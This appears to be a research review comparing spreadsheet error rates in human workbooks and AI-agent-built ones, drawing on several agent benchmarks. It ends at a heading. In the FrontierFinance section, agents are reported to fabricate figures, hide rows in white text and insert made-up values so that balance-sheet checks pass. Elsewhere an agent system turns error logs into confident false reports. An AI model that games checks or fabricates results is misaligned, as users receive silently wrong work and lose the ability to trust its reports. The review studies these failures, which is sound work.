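Most of the effects were small, but a few were very large. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the 70 errors with an effect, because the other four were in cells that had started at zero. The change was under 10% for 47 of the 66 and over 100% for four. The largest error in dollars was \$110.5 million.

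The number of errors in a workbook was a poor guide to how large they were. The \$110.5 million error was in a workbook with seven errors, while the largest error in the workbook with 44 errors was about \$217,000.

| Severity | Errors | Workbooks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed error | 117 | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Changed a value | 70 | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Changed a value by 10% or more | 19 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
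| Changed a value by more than 100% | 4 | 4 of 25 (16%) |

### Whether the errors do harm

Panko concludes from this evidence that a large spreadsheet very likely contains at least one incorrect bottom-line value. Powell and colleagues in the Dartmouth group conclude instead that many errors are harmless and devastating ones are rare, though they describe these as hypotheses for further research.

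The two conclusions mostly concern different things, individual errors and whole workbooks. Only about one confirmed error in six changed a value by 10% or more, which supports the Dartmouth view of individual errors. But a workbook can contain several errors, and almost a third of the workbooks had at least one that large. Someone who relies on a workbook is exposed to all of its errors, so Panko's way of counting is closer to their risk.

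Panko's claim about bottom-line values goes further than the audits support. In 14 of the 25 workbooks, the auditors found no error that changed any value. They may have missed errors in some of these, and volunteers may have submitted unusually good workbooks. Still, there is much stronger evidence that most large spreadsheets contain an error than that most give a wrong answer to the question their users care about.

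People who quote the audits often miss this distinction. An article published by ICAEW, an accountancy body, cites an often-quoted statistic that 90% of spreadsheets contain material errors, and discusses the apparent paradox that businesses still rely heavily on them. The audits mostly counted errors of any size. KPMG's was an exception and reported "major" errors in 91% of spreadsheets. But professional auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 thought that only about 5% had "serious" errors. KPMG and these auditors must have meant very different things by "major" and "serious".

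Managers' accounts also suggest that many errors do little damage. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts, all but one of whom had encountered spreadsheet errors. Of the 44 whose views the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences. Of the other 19, nine did not use spreadsheets directly for important decisions, and ten did but were not especially worried.

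Some of the ten may have had good reason. Interviewees described spreadsheets as one of several sources of information, which they weighed against their own experience. A budget might show the scale of a proposed project without settling whether it should be approved, so a moderate error in the budget need not change the decision. Others trusted themselves to notice any error large enough to matter. But people can report only the errors they discovered, and some of those had gone unnoticed for a long time. One large nonprofit used a faulty worksheet for return on investment for several years, affecting contracts worth about \$10 million.

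Public failures suggest that the harm an error does depends heavily on how the spreadsheet is used. Thorne and Collins classified 121 incidents reported from 1995 to 2026 and found that the size of the error rarely distinguished the serious cases. In 2018 an arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. The discovery of a similar kind of error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, revealed about \$330,000 of unexpected revenue. Because the collection includes only failures that became public, it cannot show what fraction of errors do harm.

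Powell and colleagues saw no sign that developers took the most care where the stakes were highest. One of the best workbooks in their study scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where the worst likely mistake was to give someone two shifts in a row. A financial firm's tax workbooks, with billions at stake, were error-prone. At least eight of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed described important spreadsheets that received less review than ordinary ones because they were confidential, urgent or the work of a senior executive.

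Human judgment also offers no protection when a spreadsheet's output takes effect automatically. At one health insurer, a database began recording prescription pills in different units, but a spreadsheet that relied on the data still used the old ones. As a result, the insurer automatically paid reimbursements that were too high.

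## How often agents deliver finished work that is silently wrong

The best agents get a large share of difficult spreadsheet tasks wrong, and most of the wrong workbooks look finished. In the benchmark closest to the spreadsheet studies, the most accurate agent got at least one answer wrong in 41% of the harder tasks. Agents and office workers did different tasks under different rules, so this figure does not show which makes more mistakes.

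### Financial models built by agents

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Finance experts wrote the tasks and prepared the correct solutions. Each task includes instructions, assumptions and questions about the main results and the steps leading to them. The hardest task would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested about 20 agents, which combined eight models with four kinds of harness, and gave each agent one attempt per task.

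Only one of the benchmark's 129 criteria, final calculation accuracy, requires every answer to be right. Many of the others concern how easy the workbook is to read, check and reuse. Failing to right-align numbers, for example, violates a criterion but is not a silent error. To pass, a workbook must be accurate and stay within a limit on other violations at each level of importance.

| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed |
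|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1, but not final calculation accuracy |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 |

The limits allow for grading mistakes. Fixed rules check 20 criteria, including accuracy, and a model judge checks the other 109. When a workbook satisfied a criterion, the judge wrongly reported a violation 1.82% of the time, or about two false alarms in a perfect workbook. The researchers calculate that a perfect workbook would still pass 94.6% of the time.

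The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16% of the tasks. A workbook can fail even if every number in it is correct, so the other 84% were not necessarily all silently wrong. The pass rate also varied greatly with the harness, while accuracy was largely stable across commercial harnesses.

Accuracy is the better guide to silent errors. The top agents solved most of the Easy tasks. On tasks rated Medium or harder, the most accurate agent got every answer right 59% of the time. It solved nine of the 20 Hard tasks (45%), but with so few tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts would change that percentage noticeably.

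Under the strict accuracy rule, an attempt counts as inaccurate if any answer is wrong or missing, or if the agent typed in a number, even a correct one, instead of calculating it with a formula. This can make a small error rate look large. If an agent had a 99.5% chance of getting each of 130 answers right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 130 right only 52% of the time. In practice one mistake often spoils several answers, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many individual answers were wrong.

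Poeltl and colleagues examined every inaccurate attempt and identified five main causes.

| Cause | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Using simple interest when the task required Canadian compounding |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank, or formulas that show #NAME? |
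| Implementation errors | 11% | Modeling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

Blank cells and #NAME? errors are explicit failures. The other four causes, which account for 85% of inaccurate attempts, usually leave a number that looks like an answer. For the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment account for 85% of inaccurate attempts, and building and delivery errors together account for 13%. At least 87% of these agents' inaccurate attempts therefore had causes that usually give no sign of failure.

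If that share also holds for the most accurate agent on the harder tasks, that agent delivered a silently wrong workbook in roughly 36% to 41% of them. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the accuracy rule also rejects correct numbers that an agent typed in.

To test the judge, the researchers prepared two workbooks for each of its 109 criteria, one that satisfied the criterion and one with a planted violation, and ran the judge three times on each. It missed 3.4% of the planted violations. When experts graded 12 real attempts for comparison, the judge had missed 11.1% of the violations. Missed violations let some bad workbooks pass, so the researchers treat the pass rate as an upper bound. The accuracy figures do not depend on the judge.

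*SpreadsheetBench 2*, another benchmark, gives lower figures. Its tasks start from a largely complete workbook, and the three best models were accurate on 24% to 35% of them. Claude for Excel, the best of the commercial spreadsheet products, reached 15%. The models did better at editing individual cells than at keeping a whole workbook consistent.

### A company model with 3,653 days

In one MBABench-2.0 task, called DayMonthYear, a financial model with a missing step can still look right. The agent must forecast a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow for every day of ten years (3,653 days), then estimate the company's value from the monthly cash flows and answer 130 questions. The task would take a person about nine hours.

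Suppose the company spends \$100 a day. The cost should be \$3,100 in January and \$2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly total of \$36,500 by 12 gets \$3,041.67 for every month. The yearly total is still correct, so comparing totals would not reveal the mistake.

Some costs average \$100 a day over a seven-day week but arise only from Monday to Friday, so the agent should enter \$140 for each weekday. If it enters \$100, the weekly cost is \$500 instead of \$700. A reader who doesn't remember this adjustment will see nothing wrong with \$500.

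To do the valuation, the agent converts future cash flows into today's money, adds a value for the years after the forecast, moves the result to the required date, and adjusts for debt and cash. Poeltl and colleagues point out that the final number still looks reasonable if the agent skips any one of these four steps.

For example, Excel's NPV function gives the value on December 31, 2026, but the task asks for July 20, 2027, which is 201 days later. With a yearly discount rate of $r$, the agent has to multiply the first value by

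$$(1+r)^{201/365}$$

At an illustrative discount rate of 10%, this factor is about 1.054. If the agent left out the step, a company worth \$80 million in July would appear to be worth \$75.9 million. Excel would show no error, and a reader with no other estimate would have little reason to doubt the lower figure.

The discount rate depends on the company's value, which the model is supposed to calculate. An agent therefore has to start with a guessed value and recalculate until the guess and the result agree. If it guesses \$60 million, gets \$80 million and stops, it reports a value that is inconsistent with the discount rate used to calculate it.

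Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents reported the balance of the company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. Another agent avoided the daily model and built a monthly approximation.

The one workbook with correct numbers still failed the benchmark because it had fixed dates and a fixed ten-year horizon, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially. These weaknesses matter to anyone who wants to reuse the model.

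### Correct answers and passed checks

A grader who only compares answers can miss an error. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, describes an agent that had to calculate a company's earnings over the previous twelve months. The range in the agent's formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer was still right. Human spreadsheets also contain harmless errors of this kind. MBABench-2.0 judges accuracy by comparing answers, so its 59% may include a few workbooks with faulty formulas.

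In this case the model judge detected the error. Yen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy at 92% against 408 expert annotations. It was less reliable on final calculations, where it was wrong on three of 12 agent attempts. The researchers also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge caught all six that affected the final calculations but missed both that involved absolute references, which keep a formula pointing to the same cell when someone copies it.

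Some agents calculated results outside the spreadsheet and pasted them in. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, one agent filled the output columns with correct numbers but no formulas. Yen and colleagues report that these pasted values were usually correct. They carry the same risk as values that people hard-code.

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe more serious failures in *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of 25 financial modeling tasks. The agents they examined, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, often replaced formulas with fixed values and occasionally mixed fabricated figures with valid ones. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with missing labels in white text, to imitate a standard Excel feature.

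Agents also defeated the main check on a balance sheet. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, so many kinds of mistake show up as a difference between the two sides. The agents often made the sides equal by inserting an implausible, made-up value. This hid the original mistake without fixing it, turning an explicit failure into a silent error.

Checks can fail by accident too. In an MBABench-2.0 workbook by Grok 4.6, a summary cell showed "OK" unless a check showed "FAIL". A broken check showed #VALUE! instead, so the summary still showed "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose summary showed "OK" despite broken checks.

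### People and agents on the same tasks

Krumdick and colleagues also had finance professionals with two to five years' experience build ten of the same models. Human graders scored the professionals' work and the agents' work with the same detailed rubrics.

| | People | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Models that were quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
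| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

The people did better on average, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks. The scores cover sources, structure and assumptions as well as calculations, so a score of 77.2% does not mean that 22.8% of the work was wrong. The people's formulas generally worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic. The agents more often linked a formula to the wrong period or combined unrelated quantities.

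A finance expert graded the people's models, while trained annotators supervised by an analyst graded the agents'. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, so the difference in graders probably explains little of the gap.

The study's model judge was much less reliable. Its scores correlated with the human graders' scores at 0.63 when it had the rubric, and at only 0.20 without it. It also consistently overrated the agents. The judge gave Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% across all 25 tasks, while people gave it 61.8% on the ten they graded. A benchmark that relied on this judge alone would greatly understate how often agents' finished work is wrong.

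MBABench-2.0 tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but it has no human baseline. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. It would, but a baseline under even one set of conditions would make the 59% much easier to interpret, because nobody can tell now how many of these tasks a competent person would get entirely right.

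### The silent share of failures

The most direct estimate of how many agent failures are silent comes from *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested three multi-agent systems on the same tasks and classified about 75% of the failures as silent.

| Failure | Share of failures | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.6% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% | Silent |
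| Empty answer | 16.0% | Explicit |
| Software exception | 6.4% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.9% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.5% | Explicit |

If a silent error is defined as a plausible wrong value, only the wrong facts clearly qualify. A user may well notice when an answer leaves out something they asked for. Under a strict definition, the silent share could be from 28% to 75%.

The classification also depends on which model acts as judge. One system replied that it could not answer because its tools lacked the necessary function. One judge classified this reply as an empty answer, which counts as an explicit failure, and another classified it as a wrong fact, which counts as a silent one. The systems used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, so the mix of failures may differ for the strongest agents.

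Agents handle explicit failures better than silent ones, which may be one reason the failures that reach users tend to be silent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for plausible wrong values in only 58.8%.

An agent can also turn an explicit failure into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. In four of the incidents, a model received error logs, old alerts or similar material and turned it into a confident false report, such as news of software releases that did not exist. These incidents show that this happens in real use, but not how often.

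A share of failures is not an error rate. To find how often a run fails silently, the share has to be multiplied by how often runs fail at all:

$$P(\text{silent failure}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{silent} \mid \text{failure})$$

Among the systems that Ma and colleagues tested, one designed for looking up information was right 70.6% of the time on average, and one that plans a task before carrying it out was right 48.3% of the time. If 75% of each system's failures were silent, the first would fail silently in 22% of runs and the second in 39%.

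The share of failures that are silent can rise as an agent improves. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail silently and another 20 fail explicitly, so half the failures are silent. If a developer fixes all the explicit failures, the silent share rises to 100%, although the number of silent failures is still 20. A similar effect may explain why silent causes dominate the failures of the strongest agents in MBABench-2.0, because those agents rarely deliver a broken file.

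Studies that classify failures by type have the same limitation. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates, or 49%. The researchers classified 3,211 of these and found that the models failed to recover from or correct a mistake in 94.9%.

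They also found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. The number of errors in failed runs is therefore a poor guide to how often an error makes the result wrong. The agents were open-weight models, some very small.

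The mix of failures researchers find depends on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report and fix software problems. Failures of external tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those in the papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those in the papers.

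Li and colleagues warn that these shares do not measure how common each failure is, because execution problems show up in public reports more readily than some of an agent's internal decisions. Silent errors are probably especially rare in these reports, since developers can report only what they notice.

Definitions of a silent failure also vary. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a failed run as silent if its last step was correct. A run could meet that definition even if an earlier step had produced an error message, so the paper's share of silent failures would not be comparable with MAESTRO's.

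### Benchmark scores and spreadsheet audits

The benchmark figures look similar to some of the audit results for human spreadsheets.

| Evidence | Share wrong | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues, 50 workbooks | 94% | Any error found, including hard-coding |
| Powell and colleagues, 25 workbooks | 64% | Any error the developer confirmed |
| Powell and colleagues, the same 25 workbooks | 44% | An error that changed a value |
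| Poeltl and colleagues, Medium and harder tasks | 41% | At least one answer wrong, missing or typed in |
| Poeltl and colleagues, Hard tasks | 55% | At least one answer wrong, missing or typed in |

The closeness of 44% and 41% is a coincidence. Auditors don't have an answer key, as the benchmark's designers do, so they miss some errors and the human figures are too low. But the designers chose many tasks because they are difficult, and the 41% excludes the Easy ones. The human workbooks were already in use, so their developers had time to correct some mistakes, while the agents' work was delivered without any human review.

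Auditors would also miss many of the errors that the benchmark counts. For example, seven agents reported the balance of share capital instead of its movement. The formula behind the number could have been correct, so an auditor who had not seen the question would have found nothing wrong. Misreadings caused 44% of the inaccurate attempts, so an ordinary audit of the same workbooks would probably give a much lower error rate.

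Laboratory experiments are a closer match, because the researchers who run them also know the correct answer. Between 24% and 86% of the spreadsheets in those experiments contained errors, but those spreadsheets were far smaller than a ten-year daily company model.

A cell error rate would allow a fairer comparison, but none appears to have been published for agents. The accuracy figure of 59% allows only a very rough estimate. If errors were independent and equally likely in every workbook, it would imply an average of 0.53 errors per workbook. That is an error rate of about 0.5% in a workbook with 100 unique formulas and about 0.3% in one with 200, both below the 1% to 5% typical of people.

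However, errors in human workbooks cluster, and agents' errors probably do too. In the audit of 50 workbooks, the average number of errors was about 3.5 times what the share of clean workbooks implied. The same factor would raise the agent's rate to about 1.8% or 0.9%, which overlaps with the human range. The number of unique formulas is also a guess. Researchers would have to count the formulas in agents' workbooks and trace each wrong answer to the decision that caused it to settle the matter.

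## How errors accumulate across an agent's steps

A single wrong value in the middle of a task usually leads an agent to a wrong answer. In the best-controlled experiment on this, agents succeeded about 79% of the time when a tool returned the right value and 33% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong one. Errors also accumulate unevenly. When models edited the same documents many times, a few large failures caused most of the damage, and fewer runs had such a failure than would be expected if every edit carried the same risk.

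### What can happen to a wrong value

Sometimes a later step hides the error. In one retail workflow that Zhang and colleagues used for their benchmark RITE, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a 60-second threshold, so an agent that receives the wrong one still reaches the right result. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that refers to the wrong cell gives the right result if both cells hold the same value.

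The agent usually carries the error forward and may amplify it. In another RITE case, a user had read an article about stocks, and the researchers changed the article's category from finance to pets. The agent, GLM-5.2, had to decide whether the user belonged to the finance or the pet domain and suggest keywords for recommending live streams. It took the long time spent on the article as a sign of interest in pets. It then looked up the user's short videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. None involved pets, but the agent treated the absence of finance videos as confirmation. It finally recommended canned cat food and cat litter, although the request had mentioned the user's interest in news about the battery maker CATL and in earning money with AI.

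An agent can also notice and repair an error but still give a wrong answer. In a third case, the researchers shifted the start and end times of a live stream by 140 seconds. The agent, Qwen3.6-35B, ran the tool again because a separate problem, a missing identifier, had caused an error message. The second run happened to return the correct times, which the agent used to fetch the viewers' comments. But it could not find out where the opening part of the stream ended, so it assumed ten minutes and picked the wrong comment as the last one, which made its answer wrong.

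### How often agents recover

RITE contains 167 cases from nine workflows. Each case has three versions, one with the correct value, one with a silent error and one with an explicit failure. Ten models worked through every version, taking up to 25 further steps in each.

| | Correct value | Silent error | Explicit failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded, by model | 72–83% | 28–40% | 51–56% |
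| Runs in which the agent noticed a problem, by model | | 21–34% | 47–59% |

Every model did better after an explicit failure than after a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 handled silent errors best, keeping 53% of the success rate it had with correct values, while GLM-5.2 kept only 35%. Being good at the tasks did not help much with silent errors. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate with correct values but kept the second-largest share of it.

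*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in transcripts of failed runs. Newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, but agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback, as is the case with silent errors.

Zhang and colleagues count a run as "noticed" only if the agent states that something looks wrong and then acts on it. On average across the models, agents did this in about 24 of every 100 runs with a silent error. In about nine of the 100, the agent went back to the tool that had produced the value, and in five or six it got the correct value. Going back to the tool never returned the planted error again, but in 41% of the runs where the agent did so, the latest answer matched neither the correct value nor the planted error.

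When an agent noticed the problem and queried the tool again, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% when it noticed but did not query again. The researchers read the runs in which agents had obtained usable information but still failed. Some agents replaced the evidence with a rule of their own, as in the ten-minute example. Others altered the information while choosing between options, or added unsupported claims.

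About 33 of every 100 runs with a silent error succeeded, although the agent recovered the correct value in only five or six. The published figures imply that more than a quarter of the runs where the agent noticed nothing still succeeded. Masking cannot explain many of these successes. According to a model judge, using the wrong value would change the business result in 146 of the 167 cases (87%), and success rates fell about as much in those 146 cases as in all 167. Presumably the agent could often answer the question using other information in the history or from other tools, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often.

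The 87% is also weak evidence of how often errors matter in ordinary work, because RITE deliberately selected values that later steps used and that were likely to affect the outcome. In the audit of 25 spreadsheets, where people had made the errors, 60% of confirmed errors changed a result.

The success rates also depend on a strict judge. Six people checked 100 of the runs, with three people per run. The majority accepted 89 answers, while the model judge accepted 69. Of those 100 runs, 37 contained a silent error. Even if all 11 answers that people rejected came from those 37 runs, people would still have accepted about 70% of the answers given after a silent error. The sample may have been unusually easy, because the judge accepted 69 answers when the main results would predict about 53. The participants also tended to accept answers that were broadly on topic, whereas the judge required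 evidence for every important claim. The same judge graded all three versions of each case, so there is little doubt that silent errors do harm, but how much harm they do depends on how strictly the answers are graded.

### Where an error does the most damage

Errors early in a workflow were easier to notice but did more damage.

| Position of the error | Cases | Noticed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
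| Early | 128 | 26% | 31% |
| Middle | 26 | 18% | 38% |
| Late | 13 | Under 18% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early error is easier to notice because the agent has less history to read, but that the error then has more steps in which to spread. The pattern is suggestive at best because there are only 13 late cases.

The type of error made a larger difference. When a tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, agents kept only 18% of their normal success rate, and they noticed the error in 10% of runs. They kept 61% when the tool confused two similar entities, such as products. A wrong category looks odd only to someone who remembers the context, for example that the user mostly watches local sports. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of runs, but kept only 30% of their normal success rate.

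### Telling agents to be suspicious

The researchers also reran about half of the cases on three models with an added instruction, which they call State Checker. Under this instruction, the model should treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and consider whether to verify it before using it.

All three models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often. GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often as before. But success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not succeed more often. This kind of instruction evidently makes agents look for errors, but they also have to act on the errors they find.

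RITE gave the agents favorable conditions for recovery. Each case contained only one wrong value, and calling the tool again never repeated the error. A tool with a real fault may give the same wrong answer every time, and then the agent needs a different source. The agents also inherited their history from a recorded workflow, and they might respond differently to values they had looked up themselves.

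### When the agent's own request is wrong

In most RITE cases, the error came from the tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested errors in the request instead. The software changed one detail of an agent's first tool call before running it, for example replacing London with Manchester, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong request. Gurram compared each changed run with an unchanged run by the same model on the same task, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

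The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. This understates the effect of a wrong request, because in many runs the agent either used no tool or wrote a call that failed anyway. In the 376 pairs where the altered run used at least one tool and no call was invalid, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents had solved 277 of those tasks without the change and got 186 of them (67%) wrong with it. They rarely caught the mistake and repeated the call with the right city.

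The models were mostly older and small, and many of their tool calls failed because the software did not tell them which parameters each tool expected. Still, the result is close to RITE's. In both studies, a silent error spoiled more than half of the work that agents would otherwise have got right.

When a panel of three model judges graded the same 1,085 pairs in Gurram's study, the measured increase in the error rate was only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22 points when a program checked the tool calls and values. The judges compared each answer with a short description of the task, so they could not detect that a temperature belonged to the wrong city. Earlier versions of the paper estimated that a wrong argument had about a 62% chance of propagating, but Gurram has withdrawn that estimate because the scoring method did not measure propagation.

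### Twenty edits to the same document

These experiments follow one planted error, whereas Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents on their own over a long series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation.

The method uses reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A program compares the two documents and gives a score from 0 to 100, ignoring differences that do not affect the meaning, such as 200 g instead of 0.2 kg. Because the program checks against the original, no one has to prepare a correct answer. Ten of these round trips make a run of 20 edits. Each edit starts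 in a new session, where the model sees only the documents and the instruction.

After 20 edits, the best three of the 19 models scored 80.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5 (GPT-5.4). These three had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Results varied widely by field. Seventeen models kept Python code essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

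Most of the damage came from a few large failures. Laban and colleagues call a failure critical if one round trip lowers the score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused 81% to 86% of the damage in the best three models, and a larger share in most of the others. In other round trips, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly. Someone who checks only a few edits could therefore easily see only good ones.

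The stronger models also made errors that are harder to see. Among the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the damage was missing content, which a reader might notice because the document gets shorter. For the Claude models, 22% to 27% was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong.

Small early differences in score grew over a run. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 when it also received irrelevant documents and 94.7 when it didn't. After 20 edits, it scored 71.5 with the documents and 77.8 without them. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.

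The score cannot show which of the two edits in a round trip caused an error. An edit that carries out only part of an instruction may also be easier to undo, and a model judge classified about one edit in six as partial. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

However, the setup was probably harder for the models than a good commercial product would be. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full, so an edit to one part of a document could damage any other part. The researchers also tried a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Four GPT models did worse with it, by about six points on average, although GPT-5.4 lost only three. The models still wrote out most files themselves instead of using code to change only what was necessary.

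In May 2026 Microsoft researchers published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and caution against treating its basic harness as representative of production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. They put the loss at 19% to 34% for strong models, and below 1% on average for Python. The point about the harness is reasonable, but Microsoft, which sells such products, gives no measurements of how much better they perform.

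Newer models would probably do better too. The version of GPT-4o in the study, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7 after 20 edits. Neither DELEGATE-52 nor RITE tested the newest models included in MBABench-2.0, such as GPT-6 Astra, so their results are a poor guide to how often today's best agents fail.

### Whether the risk stays constant

DELEGATE-52 allows a test of the compounding formula on models' work. If every round trip has the same risk $p$ of a critical failure, the share of runs with at least one such failure after ten round trips should be $1-(1-p)^{10}$. The first round trip (edits 1 and 2) gives an estimate of $p$.

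| Model | Runs with a critical failure by edit 2 | Predicted by edit 20 | Observed by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55% |

The formula predicts too many failures for all three models. One possible reason is clustering, which also made the formula fail for workbooks. If some documents are much harder than others, most runs on the hard documents fail early, and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones.

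Differences between documents could explain nearly all of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, even if the risk for each document never changed. Suppose the model never has a critical failure on half of the documents and has a 27.4% risk per round trip on the other half. The average risk in the first round trip is then 13.7%, as observed. By edit 10, 40% of runs would have had a critical failure, and by edit 20, 48%, compared with the observed 40% and 50%. Real documents won't fall so neatly into two groups.

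Repetition is another possible reason. Each set of documents came with only five to ten different editing tasks, so the later round trips often repeated earlier ones. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by having models repeat a single task ten times. GPT-5.4 scored 87 after 20 edits, compared with 67 on the same sets of documents when the tasks varied. They think a model that repeats a task settles into a stable cycle and makes few new mistakes.

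The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this explanation better. Its risk hardly changed up to edit 12, and the formula predicts the share of runs with a failure almost exactly (33% predicted, 32% observed). The risk fell only after that, when many tasks were repeats. For Claude Opus 4.6, the risk among runs that had not yet failed fell from 13.7% to about 8% in the second round trip, before any task had come up twice. Repetition cannot explain that drop, so both causes probably contribute.

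It matters which cause is more important. Clustering also occurs in real work, where some documents are harder than others. But a company that gives an agent 20 different tasks does not benefit from repetition, so its results might be closer to the formula's prediction. Laban and colleagues also expect the models would have done more damage if every task had been new.

Repeated edits still did some harm. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits without adding new tasks, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, though more slowly, from 73 after 20 edits to 59 after 100.

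### Whether one mistake leads to another

The compounding formula also assumes that a mistake does not make the next one more likely. In DELEGATE-52, every edit started in a new session, so an earlier mistake could affect a later edit only through the damaged document. Most agents, however, keep their whole history in context, including their own mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge that a long task required, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were in the context, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect. If many of today's agents reason in this way, self-conditioning may be weaker in them than in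 the models in the original experiment.

Where self-conditioning occurs, an early error in a run tends to lead to more errors, so errors cluster in some runs, as they do in some workbooks.

Steps can also become harder for a reason unrelated to earlier mistakes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The model worked on each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions.

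In the short version, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got those 24 steps right, compared with 573 (72%) in the long version. Earlier mistakes cannot explain this difference, because the comparison counts only runs with no mistake in the first 24 steps. In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the request accounted for most of the effect. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half.

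Here the compounding formula errs in the opposite direction, overestimating success. If 87% of runs complete 24 steps correctly and the risk per step stays the same, at least 76% should complete 48 steps correctly. Based on Zhao's figures, at most 22% did so in this experiment.

Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate fell back to about that of a short task. Splitting a long job into shorter ones may therefore help, but only if something checks the value passed from one part to the next. These were arithmetic exercises with two small models, so the size of the effect could be very different in real agent work.

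### Half-lives

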